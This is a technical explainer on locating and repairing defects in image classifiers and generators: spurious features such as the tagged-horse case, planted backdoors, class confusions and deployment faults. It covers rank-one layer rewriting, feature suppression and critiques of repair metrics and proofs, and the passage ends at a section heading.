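# Locating and repairing defects in image models with small edits and few examples

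## What counts as a defect, an edit and a successful repair

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "horse" or "cat". A defect is a specific error that the classifier repeats under a certain condition, such as when a copyright tag appears in a corner. A classifier can have a defect even if it is right about nearly every picture in a test. A correct prediction based on the wrong evidence also counts as a defect, because the prediction fails when that evidence is missing. Model repair means removing a defect from a trained network with a small change, without retraining the whole network and often with very few pictures. Researchers repair image generators in much the same way.

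### From pixels to class scores

A computer represents a colour photograph as a grid of numbers, with three colour values per pixel, so a 224 by 224 pixel image has 150,528 numbers. A classifier passes these through a stack of layers. Each layer combines its inputs according to its weights, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the result on. A layer's activations are the numbers it outputs for a given image, and a unit is one channel of that output. Units in early layers typically respond to edges or colours, and units in deeper layers to larger things such as wheels or fur.

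The activations just before the final layer are the image's features, written f(x) for an image x. ResNet-50, a widely used network, has 2,048 of them. The final layer turns them into one score per class:

z = W f(x) + b

The matrix W has one row per class, and b adds one constant per class. The network predicts the class with the highest score. With 30 classes, this layer holds 61,470 of the network's roughly 24 million parameters.

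Gradient descent sets all these weights during training by repeatedly adjusting each one in the direction that lowers the error on labelled photographs. Relying on any image property that correlates with a class in those photographs lowers the error, whether or not the property has anything to do with the class.

An edit changes weights or activations directly. A small edit to the final layer shows how it works, and also why edits spill over. Suppose a group of images should go to class t but the network puts them in class y, and suppose their features have a common pattern d, called a feature direction. The edit adds a multiple β of d to the row for t and subtracts the same amount from the row for y:

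W′ = W + β(e_t − e_y)dᵀ

Here e_t and e_y are vectors that pick out the two rows. The edit is rank-one because it is the product of one column vector and one row vector. For any image x, it raises the score of t relative to y by 2β dᵀf(x). An image whose features have no component along d keeps all its scores. But an unrelated image's features may also have a component along d, and if its top two scores were close, the edit can change its predicted class. Correct behaviour spoiled in this way is called collateral damage. Ropinski and Kranz (2026), in *Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming*, gave language models tools for editing classifiers and found that the models wrote edits of roughly this form in almost every case.

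### Six kinds of defect

A spurious feature is a property that goes with a class in the training data without defining it. The best-known case comes from *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), which examined an older, non-neural type of classifier trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag in a corner. When the researchers cut the tag out, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted it onto a picture of a Ferrari, the classifier's label changed from "car" to "horse". A neural network fine-tuned on the same photographs relied on the horse and rider instead, so a misleading pattern in the data does not guarantee a defect in the model. That network had a different defect, however, as it recognised aeroplanes partly by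 the padding at the image border. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. It used skin-lesion photographs in which coloured patches appear beside some benign lesions, and a classifier learned to treat a patch as a sign that the lesion was benign.

A backdoor is a defect that an attacker plants by adding a trigger pattern to some of the training images and giving those images a false label. In an example from Yang and colleagues, the network correctly recognises an agama, a lizard, but predicts "tench", a fish, when the trigger appears in the picture.

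A network can confuse two classes even when the picture contains no foreign object. CIFAR-100 is a collection of small photographs whose 100 classes are grouped into 20 broader ones, and a network trained on the broader classes regularly mistakes some of them for others. Ropinski and Kranz picked the eight worst pairs as targets for repair. For subgroups on which a network performs poorly, they used PACS, which contains the same seven classes in several visual styles. The network may classify photographs of a class well but fail on sketches of it.

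A fault can also enter after training, when someone moves a model to another system. Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?*, reproduced several such faults: images that arrive with their colour channels in reverse order, a file converter that flips the kernels (the small grids of weights that a layer slides across the image), and software that reads the coordinates of a detected object's box in the wrong order. The model still runs and its outputs look plausible. These faults are convenient for research because the right answer is known. The intact model exists, and most of the faults have an exact inverse.

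*DiffDoctor* (2025) sorts the visible artefacts of image generators into distorted shapes such as mangled hands or lettering, unreasonable content such as extra limbs, and stray watermarks. These artefacts remain common. In *When Composition Doesn't Add Up*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) showed people 600 images that Midjourney, Imagen and FLUX had made from complicated prompts. Most viewers found no defect in 136 images of objects or scenes, but in only 18 images of people or hands. Earlier work gives reason to hope that artefacts can be repaired inside the network. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) examined a 512-unit layer of a generator and took about ten minutes to identify 20 units that accounted for typical artefacts.

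Researchers have developed five approaches to repairing these defects. The first rewrites one layer from a single example, changing one weight matrix so that a defective image produces the outputs its clean version would have produced. The second suppresses the features behind an error by switching off the units, or removing the feature direction, that the error depends on. The third corrects the data by adding or rebalancing pictures, then fine-tunes the model, training some or all of its weights further by gradient descent. The fourth treats the right answers as conditions and uses search or constraint solving to find weights that meet them. *CG4AI* (2026), for example, sets one hard constraint per misclassified digit. The fifth uses language-model agents, which inspect the network through software tools, diagnose the defect, edit the weights and check the effect. Most of this work involves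 localisation, which means finding the layer, unit, direction or weight that the defect depends on.

### What a repair trades

Every repair involves a trade-off between removing the defect on images not used in the repair, limiting damage to the model's other behaviour, and using few examples. Testing on new images matters because a network can easily memorise the right answers for, say, eight pictures.

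Researchers measure removal differently for each kind of defect. For a backdoor, they usually report the attack success rate, the share of images with the trigger that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen class. For a spurious feature, Yang and colleagues compare accuracy on images with and without it, and a good repair closes the gap between the two. Their skin-lesion classifier was right on 87.5% of the images with patches and 61.5% of those without, a gap of 26 points.

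A failed repair can also close the gap in accuracy between images with and without the pattern. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, one of the older methods tested left a gap of only 0.23 points because accuracy on the affected class had fallen to about 17% both with and without the pattern. Overall accuracy, the share of all ordinary test images classified correctly, was still 88.29%.

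For confusions and subgroups, Ropinski and Kranz define success as the fraction of targeted test errors that the edit corrects, side effect as the fraction of previously correct images outside the target group that become wrong, and net score as success minus side effect. The net score is a reasonable summary, but it can hide a loss of accuracy because the two fractions have very different denominators. For example, if a test set has 50 targeted errors and 8,000 correct images outside the target group, an edit that fixes 40 of the errors and breaks 320 of the correct images gets a net score of 0.80 − 0.04 = 0.76, even though the network now makes 280 more mistakes than before. The edits in their study lowered overall accuracy by three to four points, so readers should look at accuracy as well as the net score.

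Deployment faults allow a cleaner measure, because the score of the intact model is available. Li and colleagues define

recovery = (score after the edit − score with the fault) / (score of the intact model − score with the fault)

so that 1 means full restoration and a negative value means the edit made things worse. They call a model repaired from 0.8 upwards, and count harm when an edit lowers the score by more than half a point. They also record misses, where the repairer declares a faulty model sound, and false alarms, where it edits a sound one.

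Thresholds for a successful repair vary a good deal between studies, so "repaired" can mean very different things. *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (2026) tests repairs on a classifier of 12 breeds that has learned wrong names for some of them. A repair passes if the network's accuracy is no more than 8 percentage points below that of its healthy version, both over all 12 breeds and over the four whose names the faulty training did not change. If a fault lowers accuracy by ten points, a network still eight points short could pass with a recovery of 0.2.

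Generators have no right answers to count, so a common substitute is the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images; lower is better. When Bau and colleagues switched off their 20 units, the distance fell from 43.16 to 27.14, while switching off 20 random units left it at 43.17. According to *Automatic Correction of Internal Units in Generative Neural Networks* (2021), switching off more units covers more kinds of artefact but starts to cause collateral damage to the normal content of the picture.

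### Why overall accuracy hides a defect

Test images usually come from the same source as the training images and carry the same bias. If images of horses contain a tag in both sets, a model that detects the tag instead of the horse will do well on both.

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, include a dataset called Squares, whose images show a small red square on a grey background. The brightness of the square defines the class, but in 98% of the training and validation images the brightness of the background also indicates the class. Delzer and Bender group the images by class and by whether the spurious feature is present, so the 200 validation images form two groups of 98 and two groups of 2.

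Their classifier scored 97.5% on this validation set, which means five errors. Its average group accuracy, the mean of the accuracies on each group, was 49.7%, and its worst group accuracy, the lowest of them, was 0%. The classifier must therefore have got all four images in the small groups wrong, and one other. On a test set with equal groups it scored 51.1%, close to chance. The same thing happened with Camelyon17, a set of microscope images of tissue in which the colour cast differs between hospitals. A classifier that scored 99.0% on biased validation images scored 55.3% on balanced ones.

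Collecting more images of the same kind would not have exposed either defect. Group accuracies expose them, but someone has to know the spurious feature and label images for it. In small groups, a single image can also change the accuracy a lot. With two images in a group, its accuracy can only be 0, 50 or 100%, and Delzer and Bender conclude that choosing between repaired models on such numbers is unreliable.

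Accuracy on ordinary test images does not reveal a backdoor, because those images do not contain the trigger. A CIFAR-10 model that Yang and colleagues set out to repair had an overall accuracy of 93.67% and an attack success rate of 99.94%.

### Three meanings of "few examples"

Studies that advertise repair from few examples can mean quite different things, and the number alone does not tell you which.

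In the work of Yang and colleagues, "one example" is a pair of images, one with the trigger or patch and the other with it removed. A pair is far more informative than a random photograph because the two images are otherwise identical, so the difference between their activations comes from the defect alone. The clean image is easy to produce when the experimenter pasted the pattern in. For the skin lesions, the team had to cover the patches by hand with skin from elsewhere in the picture, and they used ten images. The count of examples also excludes the further images the method uses to check overall accuracy after each round of editing, stopping if the drop in accuracy exceeds a set limit.

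A confusion or a badly served subgroup has no counterpart, because a property such as being a sketch can't be removed from an image. Here, "few examples" means a few dozen labelled images. Ropinski and Kranz use eight correctly labelled images of the error and 64 reference images whose predictions should not change. The reference images use the network's own predictions as labels, so they need no manual labelling. One of Delzer and Bender's methods uses a set of similar size to retrain the final layer, with eight images from each of four groups. These 32 images need both group and class labels, and the team also used the validation set to decide when to stop training.

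The third meaning is a small clean set that never shows the defect. Someone who downloads a network and suspects a backdoor may have a hundred ordinary photographs but no copy of the trigger. The photographs show what the network should keep doing but not what it should stop doing, so a hundred of them may well be less useful than one pair. The owner also can't use them to check whether a repair worked, because measuring the attack success rate requires the trigger.

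### A worked example: the tagged horse

A toy version of the horse classifier shows how the strength of an edit matters. Let the horse score be

c + w·s − 0.9

where c is the evidence of an actual horse in the picture, s is 1 if there is a copyright tag and 0 if not, and w is the weight on the tag. A positive score means "horse". Training has left w at 2. The edit lowers w and touches nothing else.

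| Weight on the tag | Tagged cat (c = 0, s = 1) | Faint tagged horse (c = 0.6, s = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| w = 2 (before the edit) | 1.1: "horse", wrong | 1.7: "horse", right |
| w = 0.6 (moderate edit) | −0.3: not a horse, right | 0.3: "horse", right |
| w = 0 (full removal) | −0.9: not a horse, right | −0.3: not a horse, wrong |

The cat's score is w − 0.9, so the cat is misclassified until w falls to 0.9. The horse's score is w − 0.3, so the horse becomes misclassified once w falls to 0.3. Any value between 0.3 and 0.9 repairs the defect and keeps the horse correct. Setting w to zero also corrects the cat, but the horse is then misclassified.

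The moderate edit is arguably not a full success, because the classifier never recognised the faint horse from horse evidence alone. Without the tag, that horse scores −0.3 whatever the value of w. Setting w = 0.6 gives better accuracy on these two pictures, but w = 0 is better at closing the gap between tagged and untagged horses, because at 0.6 the tag still decides the outcome. Setting w = 0 and lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 would achieve both, but that adds a second change, which is safe only if no cat or dog scores between 0.5 and 0.9 on horse evidence.

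The comfortable range for w is not guaranteed either. Write c_min for the weakest evidence in any tagged horse and c_max for the strongest in any tagged picture of something else. A harmless repair then needs

0.9 − c_min < w ≤ 0.9 − c_max

and such a w exists only if c_max is smaller than c_min. Add a tagged donkey that looks a good deal like a horse, with c = 0.7. It needs w at 0.2 or below, the faint horse needs it above 0.3, and no setting of that one weight gets both right.

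## Rewriting one layer from a single example

In the toy horse classifier, the copyright tag had its own weight, so reducing that weight repaired the defect. Real networks rarely have such a weight. A tag activates many units, most of which also respond to other things, so repairing the defect means working out which combination of weights to change and by how much.

*Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (Bau, Liu and colleagues, 2020) presents a method for editing image generators that treats a layer as a memory. On this view, the layer's weights store associations between patterns of incoming and outgoing activations. A defect is a wrong association, which a repairer can overwrite while leaving the others almost unchanged. In a blog post about the work, Bau (2020) wrote, "We change a rule by rewriting a single entry of this memory." If this view is right, a single example should be enough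 to repair a defect, because one example can specify an association.

### Keys, values and the rank-one edit

Consider a layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix:

v = Wk

The input k is the key, and the output v is the value the layer retrieves for it. A convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position in the image, and each key is the list of activations at one position. Bau and colleagues give the example of a layer with 512 input channels, 256 output channels and a 3 by 3 kernel. Each key has 512 numbers, and each value has 2,304, which is 256 for each position in a 3 by 3 patch of the output.

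The idea that a matrix can act as a memory dates from the 1970s. Suppose the keys all have length one and are perpendicular to each other. Then the matrix

W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + …

recalls every value perfectly, because multiplying it by k₁ gives v₁ and cancels all the other terms. Storing a new pair means adding one more term. But a matrix with 512 columns has room for only 512 perpendicular keys, and a real layer receives a key from every position of every picture. Its keys overlap, so changing the output for one of them changes the output for others too. The best a repairer can do is keep the total change small.

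To find the edit that does this, put the keys from a large set of ordinary images side by side as the columns of a matrix K, and the layer's present outputs for them in a matrix V. Let k* be the key with the wrong value and v* the value it should have. The new weights W′ should then

minimise ‖V − W′K‖² subject to W′k* = v*

This is a least-squares problem with one constraint. Setting the derivative to zero gives

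W′KKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λk*ᵀ

where the column vector Λ comes from the constraint. Write C for KKᵀ. The old weights satisfy WC = VKᵀ, simply because V is what the layer outputs now. Subtracting this from the line above leaves (W′ − W)C = Λk*ᵀ, and so

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

This is a rank-one edit. The matrix C records how strongly each pair of input features occurs together in ordinary images, and a repairer can compute it once and keep it. The vector C⁻¹k* is the only input direction along which the layer's response changes. Λ has one number per output and sets the size of the change. In the purely linear case the constraint fixes it:

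Λ = (v* − Wk*) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

It follows that the output for any other key k shifts by the full correction v* − Wk* multiplied by the fraction

(k*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

This fraction measures the edit's unintended effect on other keys in the layer, and a small example shows how C⁻¹ changes it. Each key has two features, "horse" and "tag". The stored keys are 100 copies of a horse alone, (1, 0), and one tag alone, (0, 1), so C is diagonal with entries 100 and 1. The key to correct is a tagged horse, k* = (1, 1), which makes C⁻¹k* equal to (0.01, 1). A horse alone then receives about 1% of the correction, and a tag alone receives 99%. If the edit used k* itself as its direction, each would receive 50%.

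So the formula puts the change where it has little effect on ordinary images. But it protects patterns in proportion to how common they are. A rare but legitimate pattern that overlaps with the tag contributes little to C, so the edit may change its output considerably.

Real layers also add constants, rescale their outputs and set negative numbers to zero, so the formula for Λ no longer holds exactly. Bau and colleagues keep the direction C⁻¹k* and use gradient descent to find a Λ that brings the layer's output for k* close to v*. In practice, they update all of the layer's weights and project the change back onto that direction every ten steps. One edit takes about eight seconds on a single graphics card.

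The memory view doesn't suit every layer, because it requires the features at one position to produce much the same output whatever surrounds them. Bau and colleagues tested this by rendering small patches of features in isolation and comparing them with patches cut from complete images. In the StyleGANv2 generator they mostly used, which has 14 convolutional layers, the two kinds of patch matched best in layers 6 to 11.

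### Horses with hats and churches without watermarks

Bau and colleagues built an interface in which a user defines the new association by copying and pasting. In one example, the user copies a rider's helmet, pastes it onto a horse's head in one generated picture, and marks the heads of a few other horses. The pasted helmet supplies v*, and the marked heads supply the direction of the edit. After the edit, the generator puts hats on horses in many different poses, although its training photographs contained no horses with hats.

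The same method can remove a defect. A StyleGANv2 model trained on photographs of churches had learned to draw the watermarks of stock-photo agencies. Of 1,000 images it generated, 64 had visible text in the middle and 26 at the bottom. Switching off the 30 units most correlated with the text removed it from the middle but left it at the bottom of 6 images. Switching off 60 units still left text in 4 images and began to alter the buildings. A rank-one edit removed the text from all 1,000 images with few other changes.

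This repair used more than one example, though. The direction came from ten images in which someone had marked the text. The target v* came from a picture that the 30-unit method had cleaned, so the rewrite relied on that cruder method even though it outperformed it.

A test on church domes shows how much the restricted direction matters. It used a rank-ten edit to try to turn the domes into pointed spires. The last column of the table gives the perceptual difference outside the domes between pictures from before and after the edit (0 means no difference).

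| Method | Dome pixels changed as intended | Change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Edit restricted to the chosen directions | 92.0% | 0.02 |
| Same layer, all directions allowed | 80.7% | 0.29 |
| Fine-tuning of all weights | 41.2% | 0.36 |

Fine-tuning had enough freedom to reproduce the example without learning the general rule. The restricted edit was less effective at adding smiles, raising the share of smiling faces only from 78.4% to 84.4%. Editing the same layer without the restriction raised the share to 90.9% but changed the rest of the face over seven times as much.

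### From generators to classifiers

A user editing a generator can see the new value on the screen, but a classifier produces no image to copy and paste from. *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, 2021) therefore takes both the keys and the values from a pair of pictures, an ordinary photograph and a copy with something changed. The changed picture supplies the keys entering a layer, and the original supplies the values leaving it. The edit makes the layer respond to the changed picture as it already responds to the original, without using a class label.

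Their first test used vehicles on snow. A classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, often mistakes these for snowploughs or snowmobiles. They took one photograph of a police van, replaced the road with a snow texture, and edited the last convolutional layer so that snowy road produced the same activations as ordinary road. They then tested the classifier on real photographs of seven other classes in snow, including fire engines, school buses and motor scooters, with about 20 photographs for most classes. The edit improved accuracy across several classes, while fine-tuning on the same example did not.

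An edit like this could easily harm classes for which snow is a legitimate clue, such as skis. Accuracy on the 246 ImageNet test pictures containing snow fell from 92.27% to 91.05%, or three fewer classified correctly. The average loss is small, but that doesn't rule out a larger loss in a class with few pictures.

The second test was on CLIP, a network that classifies a picture by matching it with written class names. If someone sticks a piece of paper with the word "iPod" on a teapot, CLIP may classify the teapot as an iPod. Santurkar and colleagues edited a layer so that the written word produced the same activations as blank paper. With one example, this edit corrected every error, though they had only six test images for this attack. The example could be either a photograph of a labelled teapot or a picture of a can opener with typed text pasted onto it. Fine-tuning several layers also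 corrected most of the errors, but the network then tended to associate the word "iPod" with teapots and became worse at recognising real iPods.

A much larger test used artificial pictures. Software found a concept such as "wheel" or "grass" in existing photographs and gave it a new texture, such as wood or snow. The edit used a few pairs of original and altered photographs from a single class, and the test covered every class in which the concept appeared. With three pairs, editing often reduced the errors in other classes by more than 20 percentage points. Fine-tuning helped the class that supplied the examples but usually caused more errors than it corrected in other classes. Neither method was allowed to lower overall accuracy by more than a quarter of a percentage point.

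Two details make this comparison less clear-cut. The count of three pairs leaves out the validation images, 30% of the available altered pictures, which the team used to choose the layer and the learning rate. Fine-tuning also had a harder task, because it received only class labels. If every example with a wooden wheel is labeled "car", a network can reduce its error by predicting "car" for any image with a wooden wheel, and could then mislabel a scooter that has wooden wheels.

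Santurkar and colleagues also ran a fairer comparison, in which both methods had the same target activations and differed only in how freely they could change the layer. Removing the rank-one restriction made the edits much less effective, probably because the layer then overfitted the few examples. It is less clear that the memory theory explains the advantage. Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Edit at your own risk*, tried a low-rank edit without deriving it from keys and values, and concluded that part of the benefit comes from low rank alone. Their edit worked less well than the derived one on blurred or otherwise corrupted versions of the pictures it was meant to help with, so the direction C⁻¹k* seems to contribute too.

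Brown and colleagues also found that every editing method they tried made networks less robust to corrupted images, a loss that ordinary test accuracy doesn't measure. Rewriting still hurt performance on the original task, but less than gradient descent on the same layer with the same target did.

### Where the memory picture strains

Results on fossils were less encouraging. In *Improving Data-Efficient Fossil Segmentation via Model Editing* (2023), Panigrahi, Manzuk and colleagues worked with a network that outlines archaeocyathids, extinct reef-building sponges, in images of cut rock. They had ten labelled images, and an expert needs about two hours to label each one. The network kept including other fossils in its outlines.

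The team took one training image and painted everything except the archaeocyathid fossils the colour of the surrounding red mud. They then edited the network so that it responded to the original image as it had to the painted one. On 215 fossils in four other images, the best of six such edits raised precision, the share of outlined pixels that belonged to the fossil, from 0.86 to 0.91. Recall, the share of the fossil's pixels that the outline covered, fell from 0.75 to 0.63, and a combined measure of overlap fell from 0.63 to 0.56. The team accepted this trade because foreign material in an outline spoils the three-dimensional model they build from it, while a missing piece does less harm.

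In a second repair, Panigrahi and colleagues tried to make the network treat all fossils as porous, because it outlined porous fossils well and mud-filled ones badly. Pasting the porous texture into the pictures had improved the outlines, but writing the same change into the weights did not improve them on new images. They suspect the contrast between the fossils and the porous texture was too weak.

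The result that fits the memory view least well came from making two different edits in a row. After the mud edit followed by the texture edit, the network performed almost exactly as if it had received only the texture edit. In the reverse order, only the mud edit had a visible effect. If a layer held separate entries, the second edit should have left the first largely in place. These edits were unusually heavy, with 20,000 steps and changes to five layers, and both used the same picture, so their keys overlapped a lot. Still, anyone repairing several defects in sequence should retest the earlier repairs after each new one.

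### Is repairing easier than teaching?

In March 2026, Yang and colleagues returned to the method with a narrower aim: repairing backdoors and spurious features. They argue that earlier work on classifiers expected too much from rewriting because it tried to teach a network about conditions it hadn't learned to handle. In their setting, the corrupted picture, with its trigger or patch, supplies the key k*, and its clean counterpart supplies the value v*. The network already handles the clean picture correctly, so the edit only has to redirect the corrupted one to activations the network already produces.

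They argue for this with two lemmas about the difficulties of teaching and two propositions about how repair avoids them, but the mathematics supports less than they conclude from it.

Their out-of-span lemma concerns a key unlike anything in the stored statistics. The span of K is the set of all keys that one can make by adding up multiples of stored keys. If k* lies partly outside it, then

k* = k̂ + r

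where k̂ is in the span and r is perpendicular to every stored key. The matrix C contains no information about r, and Yang and colleagues argue that the edit will therefore disturb existing associations. Their matching proposition, which they call rectifiability, is that the problem disappears in repair. The network saw both clean and corrupted images in training, so k* is among the stored keys and r is zero.

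The proposition is true by definition, since they define K to include k*. The harm it is supposed to prevent is doubtful. In their proof, the part of the edit that comes from r points in the direction of r. Since r is perpendicular to every stored key, this part changes no stored output. A perpendicular key is the ideal case for a linear memory. This part of the edit could damage only images whose keys also lie partly outside the span of the stored keys.

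Adding k* to the statistics doesn't alter the edit either. A standard identity for matrix inverses gives

(C + k*k*ᵀ)⁻¹k* = C⁻¹k* / (1 + k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

The right-hand side points in the same direction as C⁻¹k* but is shorter, and in the linear case Λ grows by exactly enough to compensate. Including many other corrupted images would change C substantially, but that is not the proposition's claim.

Yang and colleagues' sample-complexity lemma concerns how many images a repairer needs to estimate the key for a new condition. They assume that with m images the expected squared error is at most δ/m, where δ measures how varied the new images are, and conclude that getting that error below ε² requires at least δ/ε² images. But an upper limit on the error only shows how many images are enough, and fewer might do. A single image of a new condition was useful in Santurkar and colleagues' police van edit.

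The other proposition, span-aligned control, shows that the corrupted features reach their target as the training error goes to zero, even with very few images. This is correct because the training error includes the distance to the target. However, the result applies only to the images used in the repair, so it doesn't establish whether a trigger still works on other images, which is what matters in practice.

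The remaining argument is that the right activations already exist in the network. This is a good argument, but it doesn't separate repair from teaching as sharply as the lemmas imply, because the snow edit also took its target from activations that the network already produced for an ordinary road. A more likely reason backdoors are easy to repair is that an attacker has trained the network on many images with the same trigger. The trigger then probably produces nearly the same key every time, so one example represents the others well.

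### Backdoors, coloured patches and birds

The experiments are stronger than the theory. Yang and colleagues planted a backdoor by blending a half-transparent Firefox logo into 1% of CIFAR-10's training images and 0.1% of ImageNet's. One of their repair methods always edited the last convolutional layer, and the other used a score to choose the layer in each round. For the fine-tuned networks in the table, they also retrained only the last convolutional layer.

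| Repair | Examples | CIFAR-10: accuracy | CIFAR-10: attack success | ImageNet: accuracy | ImageNet: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 93.67% | 99.94% | 69.05% | 87.24% |
| Fine-tuning | 1 | 90.83% | 73.07% | 65.95% | 79.91% |
| Fine-tuning | 20 | 91.58% | 13.22% | 68.42% | 21.86% |
| Rewriting, last layer | 1 | 92.93% | 2.57% | 67.87% | 3.01% |
| Rewriting, chosen layer | 1 | 93.65% | 1.34% | 66.77% | 1.61% |
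| Rewriting, chosen layer | 20 | 93.61% | 0.26% | 68.84% | 0.12% |

On CIFAR-10, one pair of images was enough to disable the backdoor, and the repair lowered accuracy by 0.02 points. The remaining attack success rate of 1.34% is close to what ordinary mistakes would produce. Even without a backdoor, a ten-class network that is wrong on about 6% of images, with its errors spread evenly, would put roughly 0.7% of the images from other classes into the attacker's class.

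On ImageNet, one pair also disabled the backdoor, but accuracy fell by about 2.3 points, compared with 0.2 points for 20 pairs. A single picture contains much besides the trigger, and using several probably helps the edit isolate what they have in common. With one pair, editing the last layer instead of the chosen layer left the attack success rate slightly higher but preserved about one more point of accuracy, so someone with only one example might well prefer to edit the last layer.

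A second logo gave similar results. On ImageNet, one pair reduced the attack success rate from 78.24% to 6.15%, and 20 pairs reduced it to 1.73%.

Yang and colleagues also tested whether the repair holds when the trigger moves. They trained a network with the logo in several positions and repaired it with one picture that had the logo at the bottom right. The attack success rate there fell from 99.74% to 6.36%. In the three other positions they report, it fell from over 99% to between 8.95% and 9.47%, and accuracy dropped by 0.4 points. The memory view predicts this, because a convolutional layer uses the same weights everywhere and a logo should produce a similar key wherever it appears. The repair also worked on fainter and stronger versions of the logo, with attack success rates between 5% and 8%. Both tests used the same logo, so they don't show that one repair would also remove a different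 trigger.

The skin-lesion test is closer to practice because nobody planted the defect. Yang and colleagues used their ten hand-cleaned photographs to cut the gap between pictures with and without patches from 26 points to 1.5. Fine-tuning with 20 photographs left a gap of 11.5 points. Overall accuracy rose from 79% to 80%.

However, the gap closed because accuracy on pictures with patches fell from 87.5% to 62.5%, while accuracy on pictures without them stayed at about 61%. The edit removed the network's reliance on a false clue but did not make it better at judging the lesions themselves. That is a real improvement, but a clinic would still have a weak classifier. The final gap of 1.5 points may also be less exact than it looks. All the accuracies are multiples of half a point, which suggests about 200 pictures in each set, so the gap would amount to three pictures.

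The improvement was smaller on Waterbirds, a set of pictures in which land birds usually appear against land and water birds against water. With ten examples, worst-group accuracy rose from 62.9% to 69.2% and overall accuracy barely changed. Unlike a logo, a background fills much of the picture and varies between photographs, so there may be no single key for "water" to rewrite. The smaller gain fits the explanation that rewriting works best when a defect looks nearly the same every time.

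### Beyond convolutional networks

Yang and colleagues made all of these repairs on convolutional networks, but many recent classifiers are vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and let every patch exchange information with every other. Kim and Do (2025), in *Exploring and Leveraging Class Vectors for Classifier Editing*, argue that transformers are harder to change with few samples because they need much more training to begin with. They also object that rewriting often requires someone to mark the relevant object in each image, but Santurkar and colleagues got better results when they applied the edit to the whole picture, and Yang and colleagues used no markings.

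Kim and Do propose working with classes instead of single associations. They measure how the average features of a class moved during fine-tuning, then add or subtract multiples of that shift to change how the network treats the class. *Learning Where to Edit Vision Transformers* (2024) trains a second network to choose which weights to edit. Brown and colleagues applied rewriting to a vision transformer in their tests with artificially altered pictures. As with the convolutional network, the edit helped less when they corrupted the images.

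## Suppressing the features behind an error

Rewriting a layer gives a defective picture the activations of a clean one. With suppression, the repairer only has to find the feature that causes the error and turn it down. The toy horse classifier shows why that can be enough. It already had evidence for horses besides the tag, so lowering the tag's weight corrected the classification of the tagged cat without teaching the classifier anything new about cats or horses.

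Real networks may well resemble the toy in this respect. *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization* (Hakemi, Akhtar and colleagues, 2025) builds on a finding by Kirichenko and colleagues that a network which relies on a spurious feature also learns the proper features, but uses them too little. A bird classifier that relies on the background would then also have features for beaks and feet, and the repairer would only need to change how much the classifier relies on each. That should take few pictures, since finding a feature the network already has is easier than building a new one. Turning features down also can't make the network depend on anything new, whereas retraining on a few dozen pictures can swap one spurious feature for another.

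### Switching off units in image generators

The crudest way to suppress a feature is to set a unit's activation to zero. In *GAN Dissection* (2018), Bau, Zhu and colleagues found 20 artefact units by looking at the generated pictures that activated each unit most strongly. Tousi and colleagues automated the search in *Automatic Correction of Internal Units in Generative Neural Networks* (2021). Their method goes through the generator's layers in sequence and modifies the artefact units it finds, in order to remove the artefact while keeping the original picture's outline.

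Both studies used generative adversarial networks, which produce a picture in a single pass. Most newer generators are diffusion models, which run the same network many times per picture. A unit that helps to mangle a hand at one step may be useful at another, so switching it off for every step is probably less attractive. For diffusion models, *DiffDoctor* (2025) instead trains a detector that marks artefacts pixel by pixel, then fine-tunes the generator to produce fewer of them.

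Zeroing units also depends on having units that respond only to the defect, and classifiers rarely have such units for a watermark. Most suppression methods for classifiers therefore work on a direction in activation space instead of on single units.

### Estimating a feature direction

To estimate a direction, the repairer collects pictures with the artefact and pictures without it, runs them all through the network and records the activations at one layer. The simplest estimate is the difference between the two averages:

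h = μ₁ − μ₀

Here μ₁ is the average activation over pictures with the artefact, and μ₀ is the average over pictures without it. Each picture needs a label for whether the artefact is present, but not for where it is. The method therefore also works for a colour cast or a change in brightness, which has no location.

For years, researchers more often trained a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart and used its weights as the direction. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) explain in *Navigating Neural Space* that this goes wrong because the direction that best separates two sets is not necessarily the direction that leads from one set to the other.

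Suppose, for example, that a tag raises unit 1 by one, while the brightness of the picture raises units 1 and 2 equally. If pictures with and without the tag are equally bright on average, the difference between their average activations is (1, 0), which is the tag's effect. A classifier does better with (1, −1), because subtracting unit 2 cancels the brightness and leaves only the tag's contribution. But (1, −1) describes the tag's effect poorly. Removing the activations' component along it turns the tag's effect from (1, 0) into (0.5, 0.5), so the tag still changes the activations and now affects unit 2 as well.

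The same thing happens in real networks. In *From Hope to Safety*, Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023) added artefacts to pictures and measured how the activations moved. In a VGG-16 network, the difference of averages had a cosine similarity of over 0.9 with the average movement (1 is a perfect match), while directions from four kinds of linear model stayed below 0.6. On three of the four datasets, heat maps of what each direction responds to looked equally sensible for good and bad directions. Pahde and colleagues add that directions from classifiers also depend on the random seed and on how strongly the classifier is regularised, particularly when there is little data. The difference of averages is therefore the better choice when only a few labelled pictures are available.

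The difference of averages picks up everything that differs between the two sets. If the tagged pictures in the example were also brighter, brightness would become part of the direction. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) report a similar problem in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, although they took their directions from a classifier. To find the direction for "shirt collar" in a network that predicts gender from photographs, they compared men with collars to men without. The resulting direction also responded to uncovered ears, which seem to go with collars in those photographs. On pictures of women, removing the direction did not reliably reduce the network's reliance on the collar.

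### Projecting, adding and penalising

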